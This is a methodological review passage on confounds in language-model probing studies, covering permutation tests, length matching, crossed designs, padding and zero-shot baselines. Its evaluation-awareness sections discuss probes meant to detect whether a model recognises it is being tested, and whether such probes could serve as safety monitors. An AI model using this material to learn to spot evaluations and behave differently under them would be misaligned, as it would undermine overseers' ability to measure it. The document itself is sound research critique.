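The real labels count as one of the possible arrangements, so p can never be zero. With 20 shuffles, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just under the usual threshold of 0.05 but too large to allow for testing several categories. If none of the 35 categories had any link to meaning, we would still expect one or two to beat all 20 shuffles. This can't explain why all 35 did well, but it makes the result for any single category weak. The simplest correction for 35 tests is to divide 0.05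 by 35, which requires at least 699 shuffles for each category.

Wide bins control for length only partly. In a bin of texts with 60 to 80 tokens, the grief texts may still be longer than the neutral ones, and shuffling the labels destroys that difference. Narrower bins reduce the difference but contain fewer texts. If every text in a bin has the same label, shuffling changes nothing, so those texts can't help distinguish the concept from length. Bins shrink quickly as more confounds are added. Five bins each for length, word frequency and topic make 125 combinations, so a dataset of 400 texts would average about three texts per combination.

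### One concept, 36 wordings

Researchers studying evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, often build a difference-of-means direction from two sets of prompts, one announcing an evaluation and the other describing ordinary use. They then score a different set of prompts along that direction. The method doesn't specify how to word the first two sets. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) measures how much the wording matters.

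Noël wrote six announcements of an evaluation and six descriptions of ordinary use, then combined them into 36 pairs. Each pair surrounded exactly the same task text, so only the wording could make the directions differ. The test set was 400 prompts from an existing dataset, labelled "testing" or "deployment". As in earlier studies, the score was

max over layers of |AUROC − 0.5|,

which runs from 0 for guessing to 0.5 for perfect separation. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) had reported that this kind of score rises with model size, while Manek (2026) had reported a relationship in the opposite direction.

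Noël could get either result from the same four Qwen2.5 models by changing the wording. Across the 36 pairs, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, with 21 positive and 15 negative values. Three of the pairs use the same announcement, of a trial monitored by an oversight team, and differ only in the description of ordinary use:

| Ordinary use described as | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
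|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A request from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A correlation over four models is very unstable. If the scores were normally distributed and unrelated to size, every value between −1 and +1 would be equally likely, so a wide range over 36 pairs is expected. Noël therefore split the test prompts into random halves and calculated each pair's slope separately on both. The two sets of slopes had a correlation of 0.776, which corresponds to 0.874 for the full test set, so the slopes depend mostly on the wording and not on which test prompts were included. This check varies the prompts but not the models, so it doesn't show whether a wording that gave a rising score here would do so for other models of the same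 sizes.

The directions also changed with the wording. Two directions from the same pair but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs averaged 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Using the last token's hidden state instead of the mean gave 0.35, so the inclusion of the wording's own tokens in the mean does not fully explain the difference.

To find out how many wordings a fair comparison needs, Noël used a formula from the theory of psychological testing:

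reliability = M/(M + W/k + P/n + R/(kn)).

Here M is the variance between models, W is the variance that arises because different wordings favour different models, P is the corresponding variance for test prompts, and R is the remaining variance. The study uses *k* wordings and *n* blocks of test prompts. More test prompts shrink P/n but leave W/k unchanged, and W was 13.4 times as large as P. With one wording, reliability was 0.018, and unlimited test prompts would raise it only to 0.021. Unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541, below the conventional standard of 0.80.

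Noël estimates that about nine wordings would meet that standard if models differ as much as the published scores imply. Treating the announcements and the descriptions of ordinary use as separate choices raises the requirement to 56 announcements.

### Scores from meaningless directions

A more basic problem is that the test set's "testing" prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions, while its "deployment" prompts are real user requests. A classifier that counted how often each word appeared separated them with an AUROC of 0.993, relying on words like "choice" for one class and "write" for the other. Length alone scored 0.595. Nguyen and colleagues had probed the same collection without a word-count baseline. Noël points out that ranking the classifier against the directions would be unfair, because only the classifier was trained on these labels. But the result does mean that any direction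 related to the format of the prompts will score well.

Noël then asked what a direction with no content would score. The test used prompts that Manek had released: 204 questions, each in two versions with different answer letters, one for each class. Manek's direction is the average difference between the hidden states of the two versions, aᵢ and bᵢ. Noël flipped the sign of each difference at random:

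d = (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), where each sᵢ is +1 or −1.

This control task keeps the prompts, the pooling and the choice of the best layer, and removes only the information about which version belongs to which class. It is for a direction with no training labels to shuffle in the test set.

Across four models and two ways of formatting the prompts, these meaningless directions averaged 70% to 116% of the published scores. For the largest model, Qwen2.5-7B, the published score of 0.190 was lower than their average in both formats (0.220 and 0.203). For the smallest model, the published score was 0.211. The meaningless directions averaged 0.148 in one format, about two standard deviations lower, and 0.206 in the other, which is nearly the same. No model's published score was two standard deviations above the meaningless directions' average in both formats, and Manek's released code does not record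 which format produced the published results.

Meaningless directions can score this well because the two classes differ along many directions at once. Let δ be the difference between the class averages and Σ the covariance of the hidden states within a class. Along a random unit vector in *d* dimensions, the squared gap between the classes averages ‖δ‖²/d and the variance averages tr(Σ)/d, where tr(Σ) is the total variance over all dimensions. The number of dimensions cancels, so the standardised gap D satisfies

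D² ≈ ‖δ‖²/tr(Σ), and AUROC = Φ(D/√2).

Suppose there are 4,000 dimensions, each with a variance of 1. If the classes differ by one standard deviation in a single dimension, a random direction has an AUROC of about 0.504. If they differ by a quarter of a standard deviation in every dimension, its AUROC is 0.57. Multiple-choice questions and user requests are closer to the second case. Noël's measurements of δ and Σ predicted an average AUROC of 0.570 at a single layer, and arbitrary directions scored 0.599. The score then rises further because either class can count as the higher-ranked one and only the best of 24 to 36 layers is used.

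The problem also affects directions for refusal, which Noël tested using a standard dataset of harmful and harmless instructions. Word counts also separated these classes, with an AUROC of 0.993. Length alone reached 0.799, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.2 standard deviations if lengths are normally distributed. Across refusal and evaluation awareness, the concept's direction scored at least two standard deviations above the meaningless directions in only 3 of 11 combinations of model and concept. However, the refusal scores were close to the maximum, which leaves little room for a real direction to score higher than a meaningless one.

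The correlation with model size that Chaudhary and colleagues had reported earlier fell only from 0.600 to 0.561 when Noël subtracted the score expected from picking the best of many layers. Noël did not run the stronger test with meaningless directions, which would have required the original prompts and new runs of 15 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

The reliability figures come mainly from four models in one family. Noël repeated the experiment on six Qwen3 and four OLMo-2 models and again found both positive and negative correlations, ranging from −0.622 to +0.999 for Qwen3 and from −0.843 to +0.995 for OLMo-2. Most were positive (67% for Qwen3 and 83% for OLMo-2). The reliability of a single wording varied from 0.012 to 0.263 across the three families, so the exact values don't generalize from one family to another. Noël also wrote the 36 wordings rather than sampling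 them from what researchers write, so it is hard to say how much the wording matters in practice.

Noël states that the study does not test whether models represent that they are being evaluated. A model could have such a representation even if this test set can't distinguish it from a representation of multiple-choice format.

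## Matched text: equal length, neutral content and crossed designs

Baselines and random labels measure how much a confound could add to a probe's score, whereas matching removes the confound from the dataset. The researcher chooses or writes the texts so that length, for example, has the same distribution in both classes. The hidden states still encode length, but length no longer predicts the label. In the earlier notation, matching makes *a* equal to *b*, so the confound's part of the difference-of-means direction, (a − b)s, is zero.

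Researchers can match length histograms, pair texts with equal token counts, write pairs that differ in only a few words, or cross the concept with a surface property so that every combination appears. These methods are listed from loosest to strictest. The stricter ones rule out more confounds but leave fewer texts or require artificial ones.

### Matching length histograms

The researcher sorts the texts into bins by length and keeps the same number from each class in every bin. For example, if a bin has 30 grief texts and 12 neutral ones, the researcher keeps all 12 neutral texts and picks 12 grief texts at random. This equalises the spread of lengths as well as the average.

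The loss of data depends on how much the two histograms overlap. If the classes are equally large and their lengths are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, narrow bins keep a share of

2Φ(−d/2)

of the texts, where d is the standardised difference in length. That is 62% for a d of 1 and 32% for a d of 2. The survivors are mostly the shorter texts of the longer class and the longer texts of the shorter class, so they may be unusual examples of both. Regression on length avoids this loss, but it has to assume how length affects the hidden states.

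Texts in the same bin can still differ in length, especially in the wide bins that researchers tend to use for the longest texts. Histogram matching also does not control for vocabulary, topic or layout.

### Pairs with the same token count

Exact pairing removes the length differences that remain within bins. The researcher pairs each concept text with a neutral text that has the same number of tokens, and drops any text without a match. The score can be the share of pairs in which the probe ranks the concept text higher. A rule that uses only token count ties on every pair, so it scores 50% if each tie counts as half.

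Pairs of texts with equal length can expose a measure that only tracks length. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) probed sentence embeddings for the number of propositions, or separate claims, in a text. Token count alone had a rank correlation of 0.810 with the reference count, higher than two of the three probes. On equal-length pairs, CPIDR, a rule-based measure from psycholinguistics, scored 0.416, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The probes still worked on these pairs, so the embeddings contain information about propositions beyond what length provides.

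Exact pairing can also discard nearly the whole dataset. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compared reasoning on maths problems from MATH-500 with factual recall on short questions from PopQA. Prompt length alone predicted the class very well. Strict pairing on token length left only 20 usable examples. On 20 examples, guessing gets at least 70% right about 6% of the time.

A loss this large means the two collections barely overlap in length, so the researcher would do better to write new texts than to keep selecting from the old ones. The 20 examples still compared mathematics with trivia. A larger control set in the same study reduced the length confound but left differences in vocabulary and subject.

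### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair consists of two versions of one text that differ in a few words, such as "My father died on Monday" and "My father called on Monday". The versions share a topic, a layout and most of their words, and are usually nearly the same length. The researcher doesn't have to discard any texts, but has to write the pairs, so these datasets are often small. The method is also less suited to some concepts, such as level of detail, because changing a few words rarely turns a vague answer into a detailed one.

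Subtracting one version's hidden state from the other's cancels what the shared words contribute on their own, but the difference still reflects which words changed. If every pair swaps "died" for "called", a probe can learn to detect "died". Researchers can make detecting particular words less useful by varying the swaps and reserving some for the test set.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) built a direction for evaluation awareness in six open-weight models by averaging the differences between last-token hidden states across 16 contrasting pairs. One side of each pair has wording such as "You are talking to a real user:" and the other has wording such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". At each model's best layer, the direction separated real user messages from the prompts of MASK, an honesty benchmark, with an AUROC above 0.7.

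The pairs control for differences in the text when the direction is computed, but not when it is tested. Heidari and colleagues took their two classes of test prompts from different collections, which probably differ in topic, length and style. A direction that picks up any of these differences could score well. For one model, Nemotron3-49B, the AUROC at the last token was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and close to chance in later ones. The earliest layers have done little to combine the words of a prompt, so the high early score looks more like the effect of a surface feature than of a judgement about being tested.

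They compared their direction with a random one and concluded that the separation was specific to evaluation awareness. But a random direction has no particular connection with benchmark style, so this comparison can't rule out style as the explanation. Noël's experiment with 36 wordings is another reason for caution, because the choice of wording had a large effect on the direction.

### Crossed designs

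A crossed design includes every combination of the target concept and a surface property. For evaluation awareness and layout, that means four sets of prompts, or cells: evaluation and deployment prompts, each in benchmark layout and in free form. Suppose that an evaluation context shifts the hidden states by *c*, that benchmark layout shifts them by *s*, and that the shifts add. Relative to free-form deployment prompts, the averages of the four cells are then

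| | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark layout | c + s | s |
| Free form | c | 0 |

Subtracting the average of the two deployment cells from the average of the two evaluation cells gives (2c + s)/2 − s/2 = c, so the layout term s cancels and the direction contains only the concept term c.

This works only if the cells have equal weight. Suppose three cells have 1,000 prompts each, but the cell for deployment prompts in benchmark layout has only 300. Then half of the evaluation prompts have benchmark layout, compared with 23% of the deployment prompts, so a direction computed from the pooled prompts contains 0.27s. Averaging the four cell means instead of the individual prompts removes this term.

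A crossed design doesn't require discarding texts, but some combinations of properties rarely occur naturally. Someone has to write texts for those combinations or rewrite existing ones, and rewriting can leave its own traces. The design also controls only for the properties it crosses with the concept. Crossing the concept with both layout and formality takes eight cells, and each additional yes-or-no property doubles that number.

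### Benchmark questions and chat messages in both layouts

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) applied a crossed design to probes for evaluation awareness, which researchers usually train on benchmark questions and chat messages. Devbunova assembled four sets of prompts:

| | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark layout | Questions from the MMLU, ARC and GSM8K benchmarks | ShareGPT messages rewritten as benchmark questions |
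| Free form | First lines of dialogues from the MuTual benchmark | First user messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations |

The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, and the original ShareGPT messages had a median of 113. To match the lengths, Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 length bins with percentile boundaries and drew the same number of ShareGPT messages for each bin. This gave 1,076 prompts per class with similar length distributions.

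The language model DeepSeek-V3 first sorted the messages by the kind of reasoning they required, to exclude those that made no sense as benchmark questions. It then rewrote the rest as multiple-choice questions or maths word problems, under instructions to preserve the user's purpose, give no answers and avoid explicitly mentioning evaluation.

The probes were logistic regressions on the last token's hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Devbunova trained a standard probe on the usual contrast, benchmark questions against original ShareGPT messages, and a second probe on all four sets. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe called "evaluation" at layer 24:

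| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four sets |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark layout | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation, free form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Deployment, free form | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deployment, benchmark layout | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten user messages as "evaluation" but none of the MuTual lines. With the four sets weighted equally, it identified the context correctly 51% of the time and the layout 98% of the time, so it was detecting layout. The share of rewritten messages classified as evaluation stayed between 94.3% and 94.6% at all five layers that Devbunova reports, from layer 8 to the last.

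Formal language did not have the same effect. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the user messages in an academic tone but kept them free-form, the standard probe classified almost none of them as "evaluation".

A flaw in the rewriting initially hid part of the result. DeepSeek-V3 had filled in answers to some of the rewritten questions, and with these answers present the probe classified only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as "evaluation". Removing the answers raised this to 94–95%. An artefact this large could easily distort a crossed design if nobody inspects the rewritten texts.

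### What the retrained probe may recognise

Training on all four sets cut the error on rewritten messages from 94.5% to 7.2%. Devbunova concludes that the probe learns the underlying concept once layout no longer predicts the label. The first half of the study shows convincingly that the standard probe fails, but this conclusion is less secure.

The design crosses context with layout, but a prompt's source still determines its label, because all the evaluation prompts came from benchmarks and all the deployment prompts from ShareGPT. A probe could classify all four sets correctly by recognising questions from three benchmarks, dialogue lines from a fourth, and the style of ShareGPT users or of DeepSeek-V3.

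The MuTual lines are the weakest part of the design. Without the rest of the dialogue and its task, an opening line is just something a person might say, and it is hard to see how a model could identify it as part of a test. Devbunova describes these lines as a proxy. The retrained probe classified all of them as "evaluation", probably more because of their style or length than because the model recognised a test.

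The length control covers only the contrast between benchmark questions and original ShareGPT messages. The rewritten messages are slightly longer because of their formatting, and the MuTual lines are shorter. So among the free-form prompts, shorter length predicts the "evaluation" label. Devbunova also matched length in characters instead of tokens. If benchmark questions averaged three characters per token, because of their numbers and symbols, and chat messages averaged four, 248 characters would be about 83 tokens in a benchmark question and 62 in a chat message.

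The two error rates also come from different kinds of test. The standard probe was trained without any rewritten messages, while the retrained probe was trained on 80% of the pooled data and tested on new examples from the same four sets. If the split put some ShareGPT messages and their rewrites on opposite sides, the shared content could also have lowered the retrained probe's error rate.

Devbunova also tested both probes on two other sources, AdvBench and HarmBench, which contain harmful requests written to test whether models refuse. Neither probe classified any of the 920 prompts as "evaluation". Devbunova takes this as a warning against using such probes as general safety monitors. The result could also mean that the retrained probe had learned to recognise its training sources, or that the model does not represent these requests as tests. A better check would use several benchmarks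 in each layout and reserve some of them entirely for testing.

### Token matching for correctness probes

*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) combines a crossed design with matching on token count. A correctness probe uses a model's hidden states to predict whether the model's answer is right. A model's judgement of its own answer tends to match whether the answer is right, so the probe could be detecting that judgement instead of correctness.

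Lu had four models answer maths problems and name the actors who played film characters, with eight attempts at each question. When a model gave both right and wrong answers to a question, Lu kept one of each to hold the question constant, then asked the model whether it believed each answer. The dataset includes only pairs where the model was confident about both judgements, so the results don't describe ordinary answers.

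A correctness direction should score right answers that the model rejects above wrong answers that it accepts, and a self-judgement direction should do the reverse. Lu computed a difference-of-means direction from the correctness labels in one subject and tested it on the other. In all eight combinations of model and subject, this direction tended to score the accepted wrong answers higher, with an AUROC of 0.567 to 0.874.

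Lu then used the four cell means to compute separate directions for self-judgement and correctness. The main measure is

Δ = AUROC of the self-judgement direction − AUROC of the correctness direction,

where each direction has to predict its own label in the other subject. Δ was positive in every case, so self-judgement transferred better between subjects than correctness did.

Differences in length could have affected this comparison. In Llama-3.1-8B's maths answers, the rejected right answers and accepted wrong ones differed by 1.22 standard deviations in token count. By the earlier formula, length alone could then reach an AUROC of 0.81. Lu sorted the test answers into bins by the number of tokens in the question and answer together, and balanced the two groups within the bins. The procedure tried several sets of bins and chose the one that brought the AUROC of token count closest to 0.5.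 The length gaps in the table are in standard deviations, without their signs:

| Model | Test subject | Answers kept | Length gap before and after | Δ before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Films | 27.3% | 0.10 and 0.01 | 0.601 and 0.625 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths | 36.8% | 1.22 and 0.00 | 0.138 and 0.415 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Films | 81.1% | 0.18 and 0.02 | 0.761 and 0.772 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Maths | 47.4% | 1.08 and 0.08 | 0.334 and 0.198 |
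| Qwen2.5-14B | Films | 22.4% | 0.14 and 0.03 | 0.422 and 0.418 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Maths | 31.9% | 0.40 and 0.01 | 0.566 and 0.628 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Films | 55.8% | 0.13 and 0.02 | 0.450 and 0.429 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths | 17.8% | 0.01 and 0.04 | 0.302 and 0.293 |

All eight estimates stayed positive, and so did those from a second version that used fixed deciles of token count. The lowest was 0.198, with a 95% interval from 0.065 to 0.329, based on 154 answers. Total token count therefore doesn't explain why self-judgement transfers better. For Llama on maths, Δ tripled after matching, so length differences may have made the unmatched estimate too low. The 37% of answers that remained after matching may also differ from the rest in some other way.

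Most of the discarded answers were removed to make the two groups the same size rather than to balance length. In five of the eight rows, the number kept is exactly twice the size of the smaller group, so every answer in that group was matched and all the losses came from the larger one. Matching removed 82% of Qwen2.5-7B's maths answers, even though the two groups barely differed in length. AUROC doesn't require groups of equal size, so weighting the answers within each bin would have balanced length and kept more data.

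Lu matched the lengths of the test answers but not the training data. This keeps length from raising the score, because even if the probe's direction includes length, length can't help separate test groups of equal length. The length component can still add noise and lower the score. Measuring how well a probe can do without length requires matching the training texts too.

### Padding is not inert

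If one class has shorter texts, padding them with filler equalizes length without discarding any texts, but a probe can then separate the classes perfectly by detecting the filler. Suppose the neutral texts have 40 tokens and the grief texts 80, and a researcher adds 40 tokens of filler to each neutral text. With mean pooling, filler tokens then make up half of the average for each neutral text and none of it for the grief texts.

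Leaving the filler out of the average doesn't solve the problem. In a decoder-only model, filler placed after a text can't affect the text's hidden states, so the researcher is still comparing an average over 40 tokens with one over 80. Filler placed before the text can change all of its hidden states. Adding the same amount of filler to both classes prevents its presence from revealing the class but leaves the original difference in length.

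Three experiments from 2026 tested how adding or substituting text affects language models. They mainly measured the models' behaviour and didn't test concept probes on padded text. The results show that the choice of filler matters, but they don't show how much it would change a probe's score.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long context and asked the model for the code. The filler was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. In a masked version, other tokens couldn't attend to the filler, but the model still counted its positions. Masking seems like a pure test of length, since the model gets the distance without the content. Liu also padded multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B:

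| Added text | Finding the code, 32,000 tokens | MMLU, 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | not given | 59.1% |
| Neutral filler, visible | 96–99% | 57.5% |
| Neutral filler, masked | 48–54% | 53.9% |
| Whitespace, visible | not tested | 36.0% |

Masking the filler hurt performance far more than leaving it visible. Liu attributes this to the long gap in positions, which does not occur in training, and concludes that masking is not a valid control for length. Whitespace, the most obvious choice for empty padding, lowered MMLU scores by 23 points, although it had no such effect at 2,048 tokens. Visible neutral text also hurt at least one model, OLMo-2-1B, whose accuracy at finding the code fell to 91% at 2,048 tokens.

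Filler that resembled the target sentence lowered accuracy the most. When Liu filled the context with other statements about secret codes, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 tokens and above. Most of the harm came from statements that gave a different code for the same word. This is a problem when padding a probing dataset, because filler on the same topic may interfere with the text, and filler on another topic makes the classes differ in topic.

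Repeated neutral text did better in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026). The paper replayed conversations in which a user reveals a task bit by bit, and replaced the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged". On 264 conversations, the final score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.069 with a single "Acknowledged" and by 0.068 when the word was repeated to match the length of each original reply.

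The two versions differed by −0.001, with a 95% interval from −0.039 to 0.035. Length had no detectable effect on average, but the interval includes effects about half as large as that of replacing the replies. Li and colleagues counted strings between spaces, not tokens. They also point out that repetition creates a very regular pattern. This may not matter for a task score, but a probe could easily detect a block of identical words.

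In *Reading Is Not Using*, Liu and Liu (2026) inserted a paragraph about a financial risk into material from twelve companies' annual reports and measured how it changed a model's investment judgement. For comparison, they replaced it with each of five neutral paragraphs of equal length and averaged the results, because they found that even a neutral paragraph shifts the output in its own way.

They also inserted ten irrelevant paragraphs per company to measure how much any insertion changes the judgement. In a 128,000-token document, the risk paragraph raised one commercial model's estimate of the chance of default by 3.15 percentage points. This increase was reliably above zero, but not distinguishable from the effect of irrelevant paragraphs (p = 0.11). Similarly, if a probing study pairs each text with only one neutral text, the result may depend on which neutral text was used. Using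 several for each text would show how much the result varies.

Liu and Liu also examined the hidden states of a 9-billion-parameter model as the document grew from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens. At the tokens of the risk paragraph, risk-related words stayed about equally easy to read from the hidden states. At the final token, the model's upcoming answer became harder to read, and its rank among all vocabulary items worsened roughly eightfold. This suggests that added text is a bigger problem for last-token probes than for probes on the passage of interest, although most probing texts are far shorter than these documents.

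### A recipe for matched neutral text

Writing complete neutral texts of the right length avoids padding altogether. The following procedure matches them on tokens, topic, word frequency and complexity:

1. For each concept text, record the topic, the token count under the probed model's tokeniser, the average log frequency of the words, and a measure of complexity such as words per sentence.
2. Write several neutral versions about the same people and setting. A text about a death in hospital could become one about a routine visit there. The same person, or the same language model with the same instructions, should write both classes, so that authorship doesn't identify the label.
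3. Edit each version until its token count is equal, by changing ordinary words and details. Then choose the version with the smallest difference D = |f₁ − f₀|/σ_f + |k₁ − k₀|/σ_k. Here f is word frequency, k is complexity, the subscripts stand for the concept text and the neutral version, and σ_f and σ_k are the standard deviations over all texts.
4. Ask people or models that did not write the texts to confirm that the neutral versions lack the concept.
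5. Keep each concept text and its neutral versions on the same side of the training and test split.

Some texts will have no good match, so the researcher should decide in advance which matching requirement to relax first. He et al. drew their random sets of tokens from matched bins and relaxed the match whenever a bin was empty. For a probe that may rely on length, token count should be the last requirement to relax.

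The models that wrote the texts in *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) also confirmed the labels, which is a weaker check than the independent one in the fourth step. Language models from five families wrote pairs of passages on the same topic, one with a concept such as exfiltration and one without it, and a pair was kept only if all the contributing models agreed on the label. This left 250 pairs per concept, though a later correction reduced exfiltration to 249. The passages ran from about 150 to 350 tokens, so one passage could be twice as long as its partner, and agreement on the label does not control for that difference.

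The choice of neutral text also affects what the probe detects. A neutral scene of a hospital visit lacks all strong emotion, not only grief, so a probe trained to separate it from a scene of grief may also respond to anger or joy. Neutral scenes therefore suit a study of emotion in general, but a study of grief also needs matched texts about other emotions in the negative class.

Once the dataset is complete, the researcher should compare the average and spread of each class's length in tokens, words and characters. If lengths are roughly normal with equal spreads, a remaining difference of 0.1 standard deviations between the class means gives an AUROC of only 0.53 when classifying by length alone. A length-only baseline trained on the matched texts should score close to chance. A text-only baseline will usually score higher, because words such as "died" help express the concept, but it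 should score lower on the matched texts than on the original ones.

Matching often shrinks the dataset, and a probe with less training data tends to do worse, so a lower score after matching isn't necessarily due to removing the confound. To separate the two effects, the researcher can train another probe on a random sample of the original texts, the same size as the matched set, and compare the scores. Testing the probe on matched pairs from a different source or writer is also useful, since a probe can learn the habits of whoever wrote the neutral versions.

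## Zero-shot baselines, and an emotion study that combined them with neutral text

Matching removes differences between the target texts, but the model's input often includes other text too. Many studies use a few-shot prompt, which puts solved examples before the target text. Later hidden states may then carry information about the examples as well as the target text. A zero-shot baseline repeats the probing without the examples.

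### How solved examples reach the hidden states

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025) used a typical few-shot prompt. It begins with an instruction to identify the emotions in some short contexts, followed by two solved examples, the birth of a first child ("joy") and the death of a dog ("sadness"). The text of interest comes next, then "Answer:". The researchers probed the hidden state at that final colon because the model's next word depends directly on it.

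In a decoder-only model, the representation at the colon can include information from every earlier token, including the answers "joy" and "sadness". Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, measured how well such information carries forward by probing a small Llama model on five-word sentences for whether the subject was animate. Accuracy was 100% at the subject and still 94% three words later, at the end of the sentence. When the input was only the last word, accuracy fell to 50%, so the information must have come from earlier words.

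Examples that are identical in every prompt can't separate the classes by themselves. The hidden state is H = g(E, X), where E is the examples and X is the target text. If E never changes, any difference in H between two prompts comes from X.

The examples can still prime the model, changing how it processes X. They show that the task is to name an emotion, so the model may compute an emotion label it otherwise wouldn't. They can also provide a shortcut, because if a target text contains "died", the model could match it to the example about the dog and copy the answer "sadness".

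When mean pooling covers the whole prompt, fixed examples also make length easier to detect, as template tokens do, unless the researcher excludes the examples from the average.

Examples that vary with the label are a more serious problem because they can leak the label. Suppose a researcher pairs each text with the solved examples most similar to it, and 70% of the grief texts but only 30% of the neutral ones get an example with the answer "sadness". A probe that detects only that answer is right 70% of the time without using the target text.

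### Running the baseline and interpreting the result

Removing the examples shifts the hidden states, so the researcher has to train a new probe. The target texts, the training and test split and the method of choosing a layer should stay the same. Several versions of the prompt are useful:

| Prompt | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Question and target text | Whether the score depends on the solved examples |
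| Target text alone | Whether the score depends on asking for the concept |
| Examples of an unrelated task, then the target text | Whether the content of the examples matters, or only their presence |
| Examples alone | Whether the examples leak the label |

For the third version, a researcher could adapt a prompt that Tak and colleagues wrote for a different check. The prompt has the same format, but the task is to give the first word of each context, so the answer for "My dog died last week" is "My".

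Tak and colleagues also varied the wording of their main prompt and the number of examples. Probe accuracy levelled off around the middle of the network each time. However, for each prompt they kept only the texts that the model had labelled correctly, so the set of texts could change with the prompt. This filter also makes the human label identical to the model's answer for every remaining text, so a probe on the colon may be detecting the word that the model is about to write.

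If the score is the same without the examples, the probe doesn't need them. It could still be using the target text's length or vocabulary, which haven't changed. An unchanged score of 1.000 is especially weak evidence, because the examples could not have raised it further.

If the score is lower without the examples, they may have leaked the label, or they may have prompted the model to compute the concept. In the second case, the model does represent the concept, but the finding applies only to prompts that ask for it. It is also possible that, without the examples, the model no longer gathers the relevant information at the last token, although a probe on other tokens would still find it.

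Removing earlier text can also remove legitimate evidence. Feng and colleagues probed verbs for telicity, whether a verb describes an event with a natural end point. The probe's accuracy on their small Llama model fell from 82.4% to 75.3% when they removed the rest of the sentence. Context helps determine telicity, so this drop is not a sign of contamination. The probe scored 51.3% on random labels, so the verb alone retained about 77% of the full sentence's margin over that control.

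A higher score suggests that the examples interfered, perhaps by making the hidden states of all the texts more similar. A small increase is more likely to be noise.

### Two other uses of the phrase

"Zero-shot baseline" can also mean asking the model for the label directly, without examples, and comparing its answers with the probe's. Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, made this comparison on about 400,000 Reddit-style texts, each labelled with one of six emotions or "neutral":

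| Model | Accuracy of the model's answers | Accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.0% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.7% | 80.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 58.1% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.8% | 77.2% |

Zhang and Zhong conclude that the hidden states contain a much richer emotional signal than the models' answers reveal. But the probes had a large advantage over the prompted models, which were given only an instruction. The probes trained on hundreds of thousands of labels, all produced by a bigger model, Qwen3-32B, so they could learn how that model tends to label text.

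The probes could also learn confounds. A language model had written or rewritten 77% of the texts labelled "fear" but only 18% of those labelled "neutral", so signs of machine writing help predict the label. Length helps too, because the median "surprise" text has 12 words and the median "sadness" text has 27.

The gap between probes and answers also depends on the chat template and on how invalid answers are counted. The probe results in the table are for text inside a chat template. Without the template, the probe on Qwen3-8B scored 76.5%, which is lower than the accuracy of the model's own answers. The answer accuracies include only answers in a valid format. Llama-3.1-8B gave a valid answer 93.6% of the time, and counting the rest as errors would lower its accuracy from 76.8% to 72.0%.

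Comparing a probe with the model's answers helps show whether those answers reflect what the model's hidden states contain. The comparison doesn't control for confounds such as length and vocabulary, because the answers can depend on them too.

In its third use, the phrase means applying a probe to a dataset it was not trained on. This tests whether the cues the probe learned carry over to other texts. An emotion study from March 2026 includes both this kind of test and a zero-shot baseline in the original sense.

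### Emotional stories without emotion words

Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, asked whether probes for emotion detect emotional meaning or only words such as "devastated". The study used three main sets of texts:

- 80 keyword-rich texts from crowd-enVENT, a collection of events described by crowdworkers, with ten texts for each of eight emotions
- 96 vignettes without emotion words, with four for each combination of the eight emotions and three topics
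- 96 neutral texts on the same topics as the vignettes

One vignette conveys grief by describing a kitchen table set for two, with one plate untouched and a small urn beside a photo.

Keeman placed every text in the format used by Tak and colleagues, after two fixed examples with the answers "joy" and "sadness". Logistic regression probes then read the hidden state of the final colon in six models. The table gives their AUROCs:

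| Model | Vignettes against neutral texts | Eight emotions, keyword-rich texts | Eight emotions, vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.954 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.933 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.988 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 0.999–1.000 | 1.000 | 0.987 |

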